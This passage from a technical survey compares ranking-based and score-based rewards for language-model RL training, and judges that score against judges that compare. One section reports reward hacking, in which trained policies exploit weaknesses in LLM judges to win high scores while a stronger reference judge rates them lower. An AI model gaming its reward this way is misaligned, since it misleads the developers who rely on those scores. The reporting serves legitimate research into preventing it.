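| 1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| 4B | 53% | 53% |
| 8B | 57% | 53% |

GOPO did better on average in every case, but usually only slightly. It won fewer than half of the comparisons in 22 of the 168 combinations of model, task, checkpoint and temperature, although Choi and colleagues claim that it is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's lead on summaries had almost disappeared by the end of training. On IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as avoiding commas, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO.

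GOPO differed most clearly from GRPO in speed, reaching GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point, GPT-5 rated its responses about equal to those of the final GRPO model. But ranks may not be the only cause, because GOPO's advantages are also larger. With groups of eight, their squares average 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO. Both methods penalise drifting from the original model, so multiplying the advantages by 1.31 (the square root of 1.71) has much the same effect as weakening that penalty by about a quarter. The GOPO models did drift faster. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would show how much of the speed comes from using ranks.

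*GOPO* and *Pref-GRPO* also disagree about amplifying small differences in score. Choi and colleagues count it as a benefit that ranks amplify small but reliable differences, whereas Wang and colleagues blame the amplification of small differences for reward hacking. Amplifying a small difference gives the policy more to learn from if the difference is reliable, meaning that the reward model would rank the same responses in nearly the same order again and people would agree with that order. Neither paper measures how often the near-ties in its own groups meet these conditions.

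## Language-model judges that compare and judges that score

A win rate gives small differences between outputs as much influence as large ones, which helps only if the judge can tell which output is better. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, had the same two judges score outputs, rank them and compare them in pairs, and checked their answers against a known reward. Comparing was more accurate than scoring, mainly because the scores often tied.

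### The same judges, asked three ways

The outputs were attempts at LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must come to rest on a landing pad. Yu took 279 checkpoints from five stages of a policy's training, with about seven attempts at each. For every attempt, the judges read a description of what happened from the checkpoint onwards, which gave physical measurements, engine use and the outcome, but not the reward.

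Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash scored each description from 0 to 10. They also ranked all the descriptions from each checkpoint, in two presentation orders, and compared three pairs per checkpoint in both orders. The simulator's own reward for the rest of the attempt determined the right answer. A tie counted as half right, so guessing would give 50 percent. These are the percentages correct, with 95 percent intervals for the differences in points:

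| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing | Ranking minus scoring | Comparing minus scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 7.2 (5.5 to 9.0) | 8.2 (5.3 to 11.2) |
| Flash | 55.3 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 10.5 (8.5 to 12.5) | 9.9 (6.2 to 13.6) |

The comparisons covered only 823 of the 6,792 pairs, so the last column doesn't exactly match the earlier ones.

Flash-Lite's scores tied on 47 percent of pairs and Flash's on 50 percent. When the scores differed, they put about 63 percent of pairs in the right order for Flash-Lite and 61 percent for Flash, not far below the accuracy of the rankings. Asking for a ranking therefore helped mostly by ordering the pairs that scoring had left tied.

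Flash's rankings were 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite's, but its scores were 1.8 points less accurate. Yu attributes this to clustering in Flash's scores. Flash gave 274 of the 2,046 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, which left many pairs tied, whereas only 2.7 percent of pairs tied in its rankings. Its rankings were also more consistent between presentation orders than Flash-Lite's (0.87 against 0.74). Clustering explains well why Flash's scores were less accurate than its own rankings. It explains less of the gap between the two judges' scores, because Flash tied only three percentage points more pairs than Flash-Lite, which lowered its accuracy by about 0.4 points. The rest of the gap came from pairs that Flash scored differently but in the wrong order.

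When two attempts had nearly equal rewards, both judges performed close to chance in every format. Ranking and comparing beat scoring by 10 to 15 points, but only when the differences were clear. The judges could recognise these clear differences, but often didn't reflect them in their scores. The poor performance on near-ties matters for the disagreement between GOPO and Pref-GRPO, because amplifying near-ties in this task would mostly have amplified guesses.

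The simulator's reward is an imperfect reference for the judges' accuracy. Both judges always ranked a crash below an attempt that didn't crash, but they agreed with the reward on only 62 to 66 percent of pairs in which one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76 percent of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention that condition. Yu concludes that comparison with the reward understates the judges' accuracy. All three formats were compared with the same reward, so its flaws are unlikely to explain the gap between them.

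A judge's accuracy on selected pairs also didn't guarantee good training. Yu trained policies on Flash-Lite's rankings alone, with an added requirement to finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge chose the left landing in 98 percent of left-right pairs, yet in the first pilot every policy crashed in every episode. Early attempts were nearly all crashes, and their descriptions left out the speeds that would distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact.

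With fuller descriptions, 99 percent of the episodes that didn't end in a crash finished on the left, compared with 52 percent for policies trained on the hand-written reward. However, only 27 percent of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92 percent when the rankings came from the true objective. The judge still ranked pairs of nearly equal crashes correctly only 53 percent of the time, so a developer should test a judge on the poor outputs a policy produces at the start of training as well as on good ones.

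### When a tie is the right answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recommended the opposite. They gave four open Llama and Qwen judges pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. When scoring, the judges gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93 percent of these pairs. When comparing, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent, although the prompt allowed ties.

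In a second test, the researchers rewrote the losing response of each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its content. This reversed about 35 percent of preferences when the judges compared responses and 9 percent when they scored them. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so order bias doesn't account for the difference.

The two studies partly describe the same behaviour, since a judge that often gives equal scores misses real differences in Yu's test but also ignores irrelevant ones in this test. Scoring had a further advantage here when a response broke one or two of three instructions but sounded assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate at identifying the better response, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

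The judges are older than the Gemini models. A score or a program is the better choice for explicit requirements such as formatting instructions, because a response either follows them or doesn't. If the responses in a group differ only in tone, their scores mostly tie and contribute nothing to the advantages. Win rates could still rank the whole group by tone, as with the images that differed only in darkness.

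### MatrixReward: comparisons on every criterion

*MatrixReward*, which combines each criterion's assigned importance with its spread, uses comparisons throughout. Each prompt has three to five rubric criteria with importance weights from 1 to 3. The policy produces eight responses, and a judge compares every pair on every criterion, giving each response a win rate for each criterion.

The method then stretches each criterion's win rates to run from 0 to 1 and calculates a weight for this group:

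$$a_k \propto \sigma_k \sum_{l \neq k} (1-\rho_{kl})$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the stretched win rates, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between criteria k and l. A criterion gets more weight the better it separates the responses and the less it repeats the other criteria. A least-squares rule blends these weights with the assigned importance.

Instead of adding the weighted win rates, the method measures each response's distance from two imaginary responses. One has the group's best result on every criterion, and the other has the worst:

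$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

$D_i^+$ is the distance from the best and $D_i^-$ is the distance from the worst. The total reward adds 1 for correct format. In the paper's worked example, eight poems all have the correct format, so this term makes up two thirds of the average total reward but does not affect the advantages.

Stretching the win rates can give too much weight to a criterion on which the judge rarely picks a winner. Suppose the judge calls 27 of the 28 pairs a tie on some criterion and picks a winner in one. The stretched win rates have a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a criterion that ranks all eight responses. Before the correlation term is applied, the criterion therefore gets about three quarters of the weight that a full ranking would give it. The distance calculation reduces this effect because it uses the unstretched win rates, but the criterion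 still lowers the weight of others that distinguish the responses better.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B and make it possible to separate the effect of comparing from the effect of the weighting and distance steps. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| Reward | Judge scores | Judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | 54.8 | 61.8 |
| Separate criteria with MatrixReward's steps | 57.9 | 63.0 |

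Switching from scores to comparisons added 5.2 to 7.0 points, while the separate criteria and extra steps added 1.2 to 3.1. Comparing also raised the average without any of the extra steps, but separate criteria didn't help on their own. The comparison version scored 60.2 with only the assigned importance as weights and 59.8 with a weighted average in place of the distances, both below the 61.8 from one overall verdict per pair. The paper tests ten such alternatives and reports no repeated runs, so the full method's 1.2-point lead over the overall verdict may be partly due to chance. The lead was 1.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy.

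With MatrixReward's steps, comparing responses instead of scoring them added 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 1.4 and 1.9 on the other two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also rely on pairwise comparisons, and the same Qwen model judged responses in both training and evaluation. Some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences in comparisons rather than better writing.

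Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, found that better normalisation could make up for the lack of comparisons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports and tested it on Deep Research Bench. After one pass through the prompts, the model scored 46.3 points when trained on win rates and 42.8 with the best method based on scores. After a second pass, it scored 50.6 with win rates and 50.7 with criterion scores normalised separately using GDPO. With the same kind of scores and ordinary GRPO, it scored only 41.2.

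The paper's own method runs repeated knockout tournaments within the group. With pairwise matches, the results after the second pass were 50.2 with one tournament, 53.0 with two, 47.8 with three and 55.0 with four. More tournaments should make the reward more precise, so this irregular pattern suggests that single runs can vary by several points. Once again, the same judge judged the outputs in both training and evaluation.

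### Checking the result with a stronger judge

Training moves a policy towards outputs that its judge overrates, so evaluating with the same judge can hide a failure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge to label training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave one directly. They then trained policies with GRPO against the smaller judges and evaluated the results with the reference judge.

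In the main experiments, all the judges scored outputs from 0 to 9. Most policies trained against a direct judge eventually received the maximum score from it, but the reference judge's scores for the same policies fell. Larger direct judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this reward hacking without preventing it. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either. When the training judge had 4 or 8 billion parameters and reasoned before scoring, its scores and the reference judge's scores both kept rising.

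The judges' agreement with the reference judge on saved outputs didn't predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8, or 89.7 with a rubric. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet the policies trained with it did far better under the reference judge.

However, when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the policies trained against reasoning judges, they found that the high scores came from exploiting weaknesses that those judges shared with the reference judge. The reference judge was not fully independent of the reasoning judges, which had learned from its written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without that written reasoning led to the same divergence as direct judges.

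In a smaller experiment, judges compared outputs in pairs, and each output's reward was its win rate against the rest of its group. The direct judge agreed with the reference on 90.0 percent of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8 percent. The results followed the same pattern as with scoring judges, including the exploitation, so comparing outputs did not prevent it.

This is a reason not to put nearly all the weight on one judge, whether it compares or scores. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts, among other measures. A second component helps only if it has different weaknesses and enough effective weight to influence the advantages.

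### The price of a comparison

Scoring a group of G outputs takes G calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2, and twice that in both orders:

| Method | Calls, group of 8 | Calls, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Score each output | 8 | 16 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 15 |
| Compare every pair once | 28 | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Compare every pair once on each of four criteria | 112 | 480 |

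Comparing takes more computation than the number of calls suggests, because the judge reads two outputs in each comparison. For a group of eight, the judge reads 56 outputs to compare all pairs and eight to score them. Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long with a comparing judge as with a scoring judge on the same hardware. Yang and colleagues measured 88.6 hours with all pairs and an average of 11.5 hours with scores. One knockout tournament per group took 59.7 hours, although it needs fewer calls than scoring. Each further tournament added only 3 to 5 hours, so the number of calls can't explain most of the difference between one tournament and scoring.

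Developers can reduce the compute needed for judging in several ways. *MatrixReward* also has a version that gets the verdicts on all criteria from one call per pair, which used 74 percent fewer tokens and lowered the average benchmark score by only 0.8 points. Ranking a whole group in one call takes even less compute, and in Yu's test it was almost as accurate as comparing pairs. But the descriptions in that test were short, and ranking eight long reports at once may be harder for a judge.

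Sorting eight outputs takes at most 17 comparisons but relies on consistent verdicts. Tripathi and colleagues found that two Llama judges gave circular preferences in 8 and 11 percent of samples. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from the number of wins and adjusts for such conflicts.

Another option is to keep scoring but reduce ties. Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If a judge assigns 60 percent to a 9 and 40 percent to an 8, the averaged score is 8.6. With 90 percent on the 9 and 10 percent on the 8, it is 8.9. This method requires access to the judge's probabilities but no extra calls. The Gemini judges in the LunarLander test gave whole numbers, so the test doesn't show how much of the advantage of comparing would remain against averaged scores.

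Comparing also discards the size of a difference. Yu gives the example of a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky one that earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90 percent of comparisons but averages −1.1. In simulations of a similar choice, policies trained on comparisons chose the action with the lower average in all 20 runs. GRPO on the raw rewards did the same, but without the division by the standard deviation it chose the action with the higher average every time. A component that guards against rare, serious failures therefore shouldn't depend on win rates alone.

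### Order bias

A judge that chose at random would pick a different winner half of the time when the order of the two responses was swapped. Several judges do so more often, which means that position influences their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 76 percent of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44 percent for a small Qwen3 model and 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that a panel of judges picked different winners in the two orders on 55 percent of pairs.

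Repeating the same question doesn't reveal this bias. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges for edited images, one Qwen judge reversed 10.5 percent of its verdicts when it saw the same pair again in the same order, but 60.9 percent when the order changed. The check described earlier, in which a judge scores saved outputs twice, would make such a judge look reliable unless the second round reverses the order.

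Verdicts that change contain little information about quality. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, but on only 47 to 51 percent where it changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found no order effect when it compared two models of clearly different strength, but it warns that near-ties may behave differently. Near-ties make up more of a group as the policy's outputs become more alike.

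Randomising the order of the outputs, as *RankBuffer* (2026) does, turns position bias into noise that doesn't systematically favour any kind of output. When Yu simulated this noise in LunarLander by reversing about a quarter of the labels, the final return fell only from 262 to 250. The method in that simulation divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, so noise shrinks the useful signal, as it does with rubric judges.

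Suppose a judge picks the first output in a random 60 percent of pairs and judges the rest correctly. If groups have eight outputs and each pair is shown in random order, about 60 percent of the useful signal remains after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Judging each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties raises this to about 82 percent but doubles the number of calls. If the contradictions occur mostly between nearly equal outputs, a random order loses less signal, and the extra calls are harder to justify.
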